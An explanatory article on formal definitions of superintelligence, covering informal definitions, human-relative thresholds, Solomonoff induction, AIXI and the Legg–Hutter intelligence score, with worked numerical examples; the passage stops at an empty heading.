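# Formal definitions of superintelligence and whether learned systems can approximate them

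## What would count as a precise definition of superintelligence?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical level of machine ability far above human ability in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Most writers use the word loosely, but a smaller group of researchers has tried to define it precisely. The best-developed attempt has three parts: Solomonoff induction, a rule for ideal prediction; AIXI, an ideal agent that plans with such predictions; and the Legg–Hutter score, a measure of an agent's average reward across all computable tasks. No computer can carry out any of the three exactly, but trained neural networks also predict and act, and some researchers suspect that training pushes them towards the same ideal.

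### The informal definitions

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that such a machine could design better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. In 1997, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote of an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", a definition quoted on the *Superintelligence* page of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Bostrom's later version, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), requires that the intellect "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

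These sentences are good enough for conversation but too vague to settle a dispute about a particular machine. "Humans" could mean the average person, the best person in each field, or a whole profession working together, and a machine that outdoes every individual physicist might still do worse than a large laboratory. "Domains of interest" doesn't specify the tasks, and people are interested in different domains. "Far", "much" and "greatly" don't specify how large the machine's advantage must be.

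Requiring a superintelligence to surpass humans at everything also creates a small logical problem. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe leads to a draw, so no machine can surpass a careful child at it. The Alignment Forum's *Superintelligent* page, edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, avoids this by requiring a superintelligence to be, in every cognitive domain, either significantly better than all humans or optimal. The change matters beyond tic-tac-toe because optimality can be defined without reference to human performance.

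Writing the definition in symbols does not by itself make it precise. For example, *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) counts a system as superhuman over a set of games if it beats a representative rational player in at least one of them, loses to that player in none, and never plays a strategy that human experts judge below average. The last condition depends on the experts' opinion. The first two are weak, since a system that wins one game and ties the rest would satisfy them.

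### Standards and procedures

The programming textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs* (JavaScript edition) distinguishes describing what a thing is from describing how to get it. A declarative specification states a condition that the result must satisfy. For example, the square root of x is the number y, zero or greater, for which y² = x. Anyone can use this condition to check a candidate, but it gives almost no help in finding one. An imperative specification is a procedure whose output is the thing defined. Heron of Alexandria's method for finding square roots is an example: make a guess, average it with x divided by the guess, and repeat. Starting from 1, the next guesses for the square root of 2 are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142.

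Even a simple standard like sorting takes care to define. Informally, a sorted list has the same items in increasing order. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of a course on proving programs correct, splits this into two conditions: the output must be a rearrangement of the input, and no item may be larger than the one after it. Without the first condition, a program that always returns an empty list would pass, and without the second, so would one that returns its input unchanged. Insertion sort meets the standard by taking the items one at a time and placing each in front of the first already sorted item that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. Other sorting algorithms meet the same standard with quite different steps. The chapter also gives several reasonable ways to define "in order", and the choice among them makes the proof of correctness much easier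 or harder, so equally exact standards can differ a good deal in how easy it is to check a program against them.

A procedure can be exact and still be impossible to run. Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) describes one for perfect chess: follow every legal move and every reply to the end of the game, mark each ending as a win, a draw or a loss, and work backwards. But a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move and its reply give roughly a thousand possibilities, and a forty-move game gives 10^120 lines of play. Shannon estimated that at one line per microsecond, the first move would take over 10^90 years, though his assumptions give a figure closer to 10^106. For practical play, he proposed looking a few moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a rough formula, with nine points for a queen, five for a rook and so on.

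That is a computable approximation to a well-defined ideal, and anyone hoping to build something like AIXI would also need one. Unlike perfect chess, AIXI cannot be computed exactly in any amount of time, because its calculation ranges over all programs, including ones that never halt.

### Human thresholds and theoretical limits

A definition also needs a standard of comparison. Some researchers set a threshold relative to human performance, while others start from the best performance possible in principle.

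Much of the work on human thresholds concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems by percentile, comparing them only with adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile, an "Expert" system the 90th, and an "Exceptional" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman at one narrow task. A system that is superhuman over a wide range of non-physical tasks is an artificial superintelligence (ASI).

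This specifies fairly well which humans to compare a system with, but Morris and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet decided which tasks count, what share of them a system must master, or whether some are compulsory. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that the scheme classifies systems only as narrow or general, and proposed five levels of breadth instead. The scale also cannot distinguish degrees of superhuman performance. Percentiles end at 100, so a system slightly better than the best humans at every task gets the same level as one that is vastly better.

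Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) specified the human benchmark more precisely in *A Definition of AGI*. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a psychological model of human cognition, weighted them equally, and adapted human tests to measure them. In October 2025 they scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, with both getting zero for storing new long-term memories. They warn that equal weighting is only one option and that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia if it scored zero on memory storage.

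*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition's precise reference group but notes that it does not settle whether performance in response to prompts is enough. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says more generally that existing efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance. The scale would not work for superintelligence anyway, because a full score means only human level. Hendrycks and colleagues use Bostrom's sentence to define superintelligence instead.

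*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026), by a group at Google DeepMind, sets a much more demanding threshold. A superintelligence must at least reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts on virtually all tasks. Each group works on a single problem for ten years with the technology and culture of 2010, and the superintelligence must do better in perhaps a tenth of that time or less.

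The definition fixes the experts' technology at 2010 because people with better tools do better work, so a threshold tied to human performance would otherwise keep moving. At the extreme, the experts could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, and then no system could ever beat them. Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, on which a system qualifies if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They rejected it partly because it sets a higher bar, possibly a much higher one, and partly because the name is misleading, since people would still have to direct the system towards results they find worthwhile.

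The 2010 threshold is a clear improvement on "much smarter" as a definition, but it is nearly impossible to use as a test. Nobody is going to pay for hundreds of thousands of person-years of work on old computers to get the human baseline for one task, let alone for virtually all of them. People therefore have to rely on judgement, which spectacular single results can distort. Genewein and colleagues list several such results, including an AI-produced, computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum speed-ups. A result like that may well beat what a large group would have managed on the same problem, but it is evidence about only one problem in one field.

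The same researchers support their view by appealing to AIXI, the theoretical limit. AIXI by construction gets the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, which puts it at the top of a continuous scale, with human-level AI and superintelligence below it. They argue that the exact position of each threshold on this scale matters less than the distance between them. They do not use the score literally because it cannot be computed.

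### Learning and competence

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that the usual definitions, which descend from Good's, conflate the ability to learn with existing competence. People call a child intelligent because the child learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because of what the expert can already do. The two usually occur together in humans, though an expert who lost the ability to form new memories would still seem intelligent. In AI they are often separate, because developers can train a system, freeze it and release it as fixed software that keeps its skills but no longer learns.

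Drexler argues that the confusion has practical consequences. People who assume that competence always comes with learning will also assume that a superintelligent system must keep changing, and so must be hard to predict. They are likely to overlook safer designs built from fixed, well-understood parts.

The complaint is fair for Good's and Bostrom's definitions but less so for the later ones, since Morris and colleagues require the ability to learn new skills and Hendrycks and colleagues count the storage of new memories toward the score. Still, a single total can hide Drexler's distinction, because a system that learns quickly but knows little could score about the same as a frozen system that knows a great deal.

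AIXI is a learning algorithm, so Genewein and colleagues argue that it should be compared with a neural network's architecture and training method taken together. Anyone who wants to compare a trained model with AIXI should first give AIXI the same training data.

### The concepts behind the theoretical limit

A program is a finite string of instructions for a machine. For example, "Print 01 five hundred thousand times" is a program written in English. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a fixed table of rules and unlimited memory. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given a description of that machine as input, much as a laptop can emulate an old games console. Once we choose a universal machine, U, every program for it has a definite length in bits.

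The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x. The million digits that the example program prints have a very low complexity. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than themselves. K is a purely declarative specification. It defines complexity exactly, but no general procedure finds the shortest program.

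An environment is a probability law for an agent's observations and rewards, which may depend on the agent's actions. One example is a slot machine with two levers, where the left lever pays a coin 30% of the time and the right lever 60% of the time. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on the history so far, such as "try each lever ten times, then stay with the one that paid more". Always pulling left is also a policy, and it earns half as much on average as always pulling right.

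A coin can illustrate the remaining ideas, which concern prediction. Suppose the coin is either fair or biased to land heads nine times in ten, and a predictor gives each hypothesis a weight of one half. Its forecast for heads is the weighted average, ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.7. If the coin lands heads, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the biased hypothesis to 9/14, or about 0.64, which raises the next forecast to about 0.76. After five heads in a row, the biased hypothesis has a weight of about 0.95. This weighted average of hypotheses is called a Bayesian mixture, and Solomonoff induction is a mixture of the same kind over all computable hypotheses.

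Log loss scores such forecasts. If the predictor gave probability p to the actual outcome, the loss is −log₂ p bits. A forecast of 0.5 for heads has a loss of one bit whether the coin lands heads or tails. A forecast of 0.9 for heads has a loss of 0.15 bits if the coin lands heads and 3.32 bits if it lands tails.

KL divergence is the average extra charge for using the wrong distribution. If the coin really is biased, a predictor who knows this pays 0.47 bits a toss on average, while one who insists on even odds pays a full bit, so the divergence is 0.53 bits. In general, with P for the true distribution and Q for the forecast,

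D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. The order matters. When the coin is fair and the predictor believes it biased, the divergence is 0.74 bits. And if Q gives zero probability to something that can happen, the divergence is infinite, however good the forecast is everywhere else.

Developers train language models on text by reducing their log loss, the same measure that defines ideal prediction. It is therefore worth asking whether anyone can define superintelligence exactly, without relying on an arbitrary choice of machine or tasks, whether a learner running on real hardware can approach what that definition describes, and whether anyone could tell if one did.

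## How does Solomonoff induction define ideal prediction?

The predictor in the coin example compared two hypotheses chosen in advance. To predict any sequence, it would need a hypothesis for every pattern the sequence might follow, and starting weights that don't depend on knowing the subject. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) proposed getting both from a universal Turing machine, using its programs as the hypotheses and giving shorter programs more weight. The paper contained few rigorous results, and Solomonoff didn't publish the central theorem about the method's accuracy until 1978.

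### Feeding random bits to a machine

The definition uses a universal monotone machine, a universal Turing machine whose input and output tapes move in only one direction. It reads its program bit by bit and can add to what it has printed but not change it. The machine need not halt, so a short program can print an endless sequence.

Now toss a fair coin to decide each bit of the program. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x. Three tosses produce any particular three-bit program with probability 1/8, and in general a program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ). Adding up the programs that work gives

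M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum includes only minimal programs, meaning those that the machine has just finished reading when it prints the last bit of x. Every extension of such a program also prints x, so including the extensions would count the same coin tosses twice.

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, derives the same quantity by counting. He takes all strings of some large length, treats them as equally likely programs, and finds the fraction whose output begins with x. As the length grows, this fraction rises towards M(x). The method favours simple explanations even though the strings are equally likely, because more of them begin with a given short program than with a given long one. A 10-bit program begins one in 1,024 of the strings, and a 20-bit program begins about one in a million.

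To predict the next symbol, divide. The probability that a follows x is

M(a | x) = M(xa) / M(x).

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is Bayesian updating over programs. Each program *p* starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ(*p*)). It gives the observed string probability 1 if its output begins with that string and 0 otherwise, so Bayes' rule removes the programs that don't match and scales up the rest in proportion. The predicted probability that *a* comes next is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs whose next symbol is *a*, which is the ratio above.

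Deterministic programs can represent a random source, such as a coin, by using the bits that remain on the input tape after a header. Suppose a five-bit header tells the machine to copy every later bit to the output. To print a particular string of n bits, the program needs the header and then those same n bits, so it contributes 2^(−5) × 2^(−n), which is the header's weight times the probability that a fair coin would produce the string. Other headers can use the remaining bits to simulate a biased coin or a weather system. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that grouping the programs by header expresses M exactly as a Bayesian mixture of probability laws, which earlier work had shown only up to a constant factor.

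The mixture covers slightly more than the computable laws. Solomonoff wanted to mix only the computable laws, but any program that lists them all also lists some things that are not computable laws. Leonid Levin solved this by adding every law whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, because a program can list this larger class.

### A mixture of three hypotheses

A mixture of three hypotheses illustrates the arithmetic. Suppose "all zeros" takes 3 bits to describe, "alternate 0 and 1, starting with 0" takes 4, and "fair coin" takes 5. Their starting weights are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, or 4, 2 and 1 in units of 1/32.

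| Seen so far | All zeros | Alternate | Fair coin | Probability that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6.5/7 ≈ 0.93 |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 8.5/13 ≈ 0.65 |
| 00 | 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 16.5/17 ≈ 0.97 |
| 000 | 4 | 0 | 0.125 | 32.5/33 ≈ 0.98 |

The first 0 fits all three hypotheses but halves the coin's weight. The forecast for another 0 then drops, because "alternate" now predicts a 1. A second 0 eliminates "alternate", and from then on only the coin, whose weight keeps shrinking, gives a 1 any probability. If the third bit had been a 1, both deterministic hypotheses would have failed and the forecast would have gone to one half. The full mixture would still have had many candidates, such as a program that prints 001 repeatedly.

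If the zeros continue forever, the forecasts multiply to 6.5/7 × 4.25/6.5 × 4.125/4.25 and so on. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, so the product approaches 4/7, the share of the starting weight that "all zeros" had, and never falls below it. The total log loss over the infinite sequence is therefore log₂(7/4), or 0.81 bits.

### Why the total error is finite

The same thing happens in the full mixture. Let μ be the true environment, assumed computable, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. With starting weights of 2^(−K), the mixture contains the term 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x), and since no term is negative, the whole sum must be at least that large:

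M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x) for every string x.

This property is dominance. (The inequality is exact for the mixture with these weights. For M as the sum over programs it holds up to a constant factor, which adds a constant to the bounds below.)

The convergence theorem follows in a few steps, which Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, set out in modern form:

1. Rearranging dominance and taking logarithms gives log₂[μ(x)/M(x)] ≤ K(μ), however long x is.
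2. Averaging the left side over the strings that μ generates gives the KL divergence of M from μ, so a predictor using M pays at most K(μ) bits more in total than one who knows μ.
3. The divergence over a whole string is the sum of the expected divergences of the separate forecasts.
4. The squared error of a forecast is at most ln 2, about 0.69, times its divergence in bits.

Putting these together,

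Σₜ E[ Σₐ (M(a | past) − μ(a | past))² ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2,

where t runs over all future steps, a over the possible symbols, and E averages over the pasts that μ generates. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, quotes Solomonoff's own version, which is half this size because it counts only the error in the probability of a 0.

The right side does not depend on time. If the shortest program for the environment has 1,000 bits, the squared errors add up to at most 693 over infinitely many predictions. An infinite sum of squares is finite only if its terms shrink towards zero, so the forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one. M needs no advance information about μ, and the same M works for every computable environment.

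When the sequence is deterministic, we can bound the number of mistakes directly. Suppose an N-bit program prints the sequence and the predictor always guesses the more likely of two symbols. Whenever the guess is wrong, the actual symbol had a probability of at most one half, so M of the sequence so far falls by at least half. But M starts at 1 and stays above 2^(−N), because the true program alone contributes that much and others add a little more. The predictor therefore makes fewer than N wrong guesses, the limit that Grau-Moya and colleagues give. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) derives a slightly looser limit of about 1.4N from a theorem that also covers random sources.

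Hutter's 2007 paper shows that choosing the weights using any other computable prior with a short description improves the bound by at most a constant. It also gives a counting argument that, for most environments, a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable.

### What the theorem does not guarantee

The theorem limits the total error but not when it occurs. The expected number of steps with a squared error of at least ε is at most K(μ) ln 2 / ε, and *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) proves the same kind of limit for a related distance. For a 1,000-bit environment and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 69,000 such steps. They may all come early, or some may come after a billion good forecasts. In a deterministic sequence, the wrong guesses eventually stop, but there is no sign of which one is the last.

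Hutter's 2007 paper gives an example of how M's predictions can temporarily get worse even after many observations. The sequence has a 1 for every day on which the sun rises. After n sunrises, M assigns a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)), ignoring a constant factor, to the sun failing to rise the next day. For most n this is no more than about 1/n. But round numbers such as 2^20 have short descriptions, so the probability jumps at n = 2^20 because a fairly short program could print 2^20 ones and then switch to 0. These probabilities have a finite sum over all days, so large jumps must become rare.

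In other cases the bound greatly overstates the error that remains once M has seen some data. Suppose the data are one complicated image repeated forever, and describing the image takes a million bits. The theorem then allows roughly a million units of error, but after seeing the image once, M predicts the repeats with little further error. A refined bound, also in Hutter's 2007 paper, captures this by replacing K(μ) with the information still missing after the data so far, which here is a small constant.

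A predictor that has converged to μ can still be uncertain about what happens next. If μ describes a fair coin, the ideal forecast gives heads a probability of one half, and guesses based on it are wrong half the time.

The convergence guarantee assumes that μ is computable and does not extend to every uncomputable source, though M still predicts some of them well. Dominance applies to computable predictors as well as computable environments, so on any data, the total log loss of M exceeds that of a computable predictor by at most the length of the predictor's program, plus a constant. For example, M predicts well when the source is a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number, because simple counting rules do. The bound is a weak guarantee when every computable predictor does badly.

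### Programs that stop printing

Strictly speaking, M is not a probability distribution. Some programs print x and then halt, or run forever without printing anything more. They count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), so

M(x0) + M(x1) < M(x).

A function that can lose probability in this way is called a semimeasure. If the toy mixture also contains a 4-bit program that prints a single 0 and stops, the forecasts after the first 0 are 0.50 for another 0 and 0.26 for a 1. The remaining 0.24 belongs to the program that has stopped. Some probability is always missing in the full mixture because, as Wood and colleagues show, any program that prints a long string has a slightly longer variant that stops after n symbols.

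*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* explains why a Bayesian should worry about this. There are proofs that forecasts which violate the axioms of probability are always less accurate than some that obey them. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) discusses two remedies. One is to treat M as a distribution over finite as well as infinite strings, so that the gap after x becomes the probability that the sequence ends there. The other is to normalise, dividing each forecast by the total for all the symbols:

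M_norm(a | x) = M(xa) / [M(x0) + M(x1)].

In the toy case, this restores the forecasts of 0.65 and 0.35. The program that stops still raised the forecast for the first 0, which it would not have done if it had been deleted. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) also considers a version that deletes all such programs.

The convergence theorem still holds after normalising, because M_norm is never smaller than M and so keeps M's dominance. The drawback is computational, since running more programs for longer gives steadily rising estimates of M, but the estimates of M_norm can rise or fall.

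Normalising makes a real difference on at least one problem. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, considered sequences in which every even-numbered bit copies the one before it, while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary and may follow no computable law. M_norm learns to predict the even bits, and it eventually learns any pattern of this kind that a computable rule can predict, provided that the rule always halts. On some of these sequences, unnormalised M fails to become confident about the even bits. The general guarantee about log loss doesn't prevent this, because it limits the total loss over all bits, not the loss on the predictable ones.

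The problem has a practical counterpart in ordinary classification, where photographs of handwritten characters replace the odd bits and their labels replace the even bits. The labels may follow a simple rule even if nobody can specify a computable source for the photographs.

### Changing the reference machine

All these program lengths depend on the universal machine, U. A pattern that takes 3 bits on one machine could take 300 on another. The invariance theorem limits the difference. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that

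|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

The proof uses the fact that U, being universal, can run an interpreter for V's programs. Placing this interpreter in front of V's shortest program for x gives a program for x on U that is longer by the interpreter's length. The same argument works with U and V swapped, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. The obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* credits Solomonoff with proving the theorem and introducing what is now called Kolmogorov complexity as a step towards the universal prior.

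Switching machines therefore changes the limit on total squared error by at most c ln 2. A 1,000-bit interpreter adds no more than 693, which is negligible over an infinite future, and predictions eventually converge even with a badly chosen machine. Early forecasts, however, can depend heavily on the machine. Suppose that a second machine needs 4 bits for "all zeros" and 3 for "alternate", the reverse of the toy example. After a single 0, the probability of another 0 is then 0.35 instead of 0.65. After 000, the two machines nearly agree, at 0.97 and 0.98. With real interpreters the disagreement can last much longer. Hutter conceded in a 2007 paper that forecasts for sequences shorter than a typical interpreter can be arbitrary, which is a problem for any claim that the definition is objective.

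## How does AIXI define an ideal agent, and how are other agents scored against it?

A predictor that uses Solomonoff induction doesn't influence the sequence it predicts, but an agent's actions affect what it sees next. The agent also never finds out what would have happened if it had acted differently. In 2000, Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's mixture with decision theory to define an agent for this case, which he called AIXI. Shane Legg and Hutter later used the same mathematics to score any other agent.

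### Actions, observations and rewards

In each cycle k, the agent takes an action aₖ, and the environment returns a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation oₖ and a numerical reward rₖ. The agent can use the whole history so far to choose its next action.

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives a coin game as an example. In each cycle someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, but a player who keeps seeing two heads should eventually change the guess.

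The agent learns its goal from rewards. A definition meant for all machines can't assume that they would understand a goal explained in words, so Legg and Hutter use rewards, which also work on animals. Rewards may be rare. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) describes a series of chess games in which the agent is rewarded only at the end of a game it has won. An agent that looked only at its next reward would play very badly, so an ideal agent has to plan.

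### The AIXI equation

Planning is a matter of arithmetic if the agent knows the probability law of its environment. It can work backwards from the last cycle, much as in Shannon's procedure for perfect chess, taking the best action whenever it is the agent's turn and the average over percepts whenever it is the environment's turn. AIXI does this without knowing the law, by averaging over programs that might be the environment. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the rule in one line:

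aₖ = argmax_aₖ Σ_eₖ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here m is the last cycle, and q ranges over the programs that output the percepts e₁ … eₘ when the universal machine runs them with the actions a₁ … aₘ as input. The equation is easiest to read from right to left.

- **The sum over q** is Solomonoff's prior, with a weight of 2^(−ℓ) for a program of ℓ bits and with actions added as inputs. AIXI learns as a Solomonoff predictor does, by dropping every program that disagrees with the percepts so far.
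- **The bracket** adds up the rewards from the present cycle to the last. Past rewards do not appear, because no action can change them.
- **The alternating max and Σ** run through the possible futures in order of time. Each Σ averages over what the environment might return, and each max picks the best action for the history that has built up by then.
- **The argmax** at the front returns the best action itself instead of its value.

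The weights of the remaining programs do not add up to one. Dividing them by their total would turn them into probabilities, but the equation omits this step because it would not change which action is best.

### A two-step decision

Suppose an agent has two buttons and two cycles left. The safe button always gives a reward of 0.4. Only two programs remain. The risky button always gives a reward of 1 in program A, which is 3 bits long, and 0 in program B, which is 2 bits long. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/4, so A has probability 1/3 and B has probability 2/3.

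If the agent presses the safe button first, it learns nothing. In the second cycle the safe button is worth 0.4 and the risky one 1/3, so it presses the safe button again, for a total of 0.8.

If the agent presses the risky button first, the reward reveals which program is running. With probability 1/3 it gets 1, eliminates B and presses the same button again, for a total of 2. With probability 2/3 it gets nothing, eliminates A and switches to the safe button, for a total of 0.4. The average is

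1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.93.

AIXI therefore presses the risky button. (With the raw weights in the equation, the two values are 0.30 and 0.35, and the same button wins.)

With only one cycle left, the agent would choose the safe button, because 0.4 is more than 1/3. With two cycles left, the risky button is the better first choice because the agent can use what it learns to choose its second action. An agent that had to commit to both actions in advance could not use that information, so its best plan would be to press the safe button twice for a total of 0.8. Max and Σ must alternate so that each action can depend on what the agent has already observed.

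### When exploration stops

AIXI tries something unfamiliar only when the information is likely to bring more reward later than AIXI gives up to get it. Genewein and colleagues point out that it therefore stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. Its equation has no separate term that rewards exploration, such as the novelty bonus some designers add to learning agents.

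Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, work through a simplified case. One action always pays 0.5. The other pays nothing until some unknown step and then pays 1 forever, except that with probability one half the change never comes. The chance that it already pays 1 at the first step is one quarter. Each later reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, and the totals are scaled so that a constant reward of 0.5 has a value of 0.5. An agent that never tries the uncertain action gets exactly that. One that tries it once at the start, and goes back to the sure action if it fails, expects

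0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875.

So the ideal agent does some exploring early on. But if it tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the change will ever come falls to 1 in 103, and another attempt is worth at most 0.46. The agent therefore takes the sure 0.5 from then on, and would miss a change that came at step 1,000.

The same thing can happen to AIXI itself. Hutter conjectured that AIXI's average shortfall from the best possible performance would tend to zero in every computable environment. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Laurent Orseau disproved this by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives the general form of the result, in which the agent permanently stops taking an exploratory action after a certain step in some environment. It therefore does badly in any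 other environment that looks the same until that step and later changes.

One way to make an agent keep exploring, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions, is Thompson sampling. The agent picks an environment at random, weighted by the probabilities it currently assigns, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. Cohen and colleagues argue that such methods are dangerous. However often an agent has tried something without success, there is a computable environment in which one more attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. An agent guaranteed to do well eventually in every computable environment must therefore keep trying everything. If one of those things can destroy it, and the opportunity keeps returning, it will eventually be destroyed. The proof requires that the real environment offer no way to get nearly maximal rewards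 forever, which seems a safe assumption. On this view, AIXI's failure to explore forever is a reasonable response to risk.

### How far ahead to plan

The equation needs a last cycle, m, and the choice of m can decide which of two agents is better. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle with one that averages 0.2 for 80 cycles while it explores, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles, the first has earned about 90 and the second 36. The second overtakes the first after 640 cycles.

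A common alternative to a fixed lifetime is discounting, which multiplies a reward i cycles away by γ^i for some γ below 1. This replaces an arbitrary lifetime with an arbitrary γ. With γ = 0.95, the agent looks only about 20 cycles ahead, and there are always tasks that need more.

Removing the limit altogether can be worse. Hutter imagines an agent that can take l days of paid holiday after √l consecutive days of unpaid work. An agent that lives for 110 days should work for 10 and rest for 100. An immortal agent can always earn a longer holiday by working a little more, so it works forever and gets nothing.

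For their score, Legg and Hutter instead count only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so the total is always finite and each environment has its own time preference built in. Delay can still be a problem. An environment that gives a single reward of 1 − 1/k if the agent stops in cycle k stays within the limit, but stopping one cycle later always earns more, so no policy is best. A finite lifetime or a discount is still the simplest way to guarantee that a best policy exists.

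### The Legg–Hutter score

The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where μ runs over all computable environments that respect the limit on total reward, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. Each V lies between 0 and 1. The weights add up to at most 1, so the score also lies between 0 and 1.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, and justify this by pointing to ordinary intelligence tests. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but examiners mark that answer wrong. The weight depends on how hard the environment is to describe, not on how hard it is to do well in. A very complicated environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is easy, but it still gets a low weight.

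For a worked example, take just two environments, with complexities 2 and 5. Their weights are 2^(−2) = 0.25 and 2^(−5) = 0.03125.

| Environment | Weight | Reward of X | Reward of Y | Contribution to X's score | Contribution to Y's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| Complexity 5 | 0.03125 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| Total | | | | 0.228 | 0.156 |

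Agent Y has the higher unweighted average, 0.75 against 0.5, and is perfect in the more complex environment. Agent X still gets the higher score because the simpler environment has eight times the weight, though a different reference machine could reverse the ranking.

Legg and Hutter use the same reasoning to rank some real and imaginary agents. They put Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a basic learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. Deep Blue excels at chess, but chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and the program can't exploit even trivial patterns in others. A learner that also remembers its previous action does better than the basic one because it can discover, for example, that alternating between two actions brings more reward. One that plans two steps ahead does better still. It will climb a playground slide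 for no immediate reward because the ride down is more rewarding than resting at the bottom. These rankings are plausible, but they rest on informal argument because nobody can calculate the scores. Legg and Hutter were unsure where a human would rank, because much of the human brain specialises in processing input from the human senses.

### Why AIXI has the highest score

The proof is short once the score is written as the expected reward in a single environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines the mixture environment ξ as the weighted sum of all the environments in a class, and AIXI as the policy that does best in ξ.

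1. Fix a policy π. In environment μ it produces each possible history h with some probability μ^π(h), and h contains a total reward R(h). So V(π, μ) = Σ_h μ^π(h) R(h).
2. Multiply by the weight of μ and add up over all environments. This gives Υ(π).
3. Change the order of the two sums. The score becomes Σ_h R(h) ξ^π(h), where ξ^π(h) is the weighted sum of the probabilities μ^π(h).
4. This is the expected reward of π in ξ. AIXI is the policy with the highest expected reward in ξ, so no policy has a higher score.

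In the button example, the same calculation was done over a class of two environments, where the policy of exploring first scored 0.35 and the policy of playing safe scored 0.30.

The equality holds exactly only if AIXI and the score use the same environments, weights and horizon. Their usual definitions differ slightly. Hutter's equation stops at cycle m, while the score has no last cycle. The equation also weights individual programs, including some that stop printing, while the score weights each computable law by its complexity. Legg and Hutter ignore these differences when they state that AIXI attains the maximum.

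The argument also works for any other set of positive weights, each of which has its own best agent, so it gives no reason to prefer the weights 2^(−K). Some universal priors lead to very poor behaviour.

### What "optimal" means

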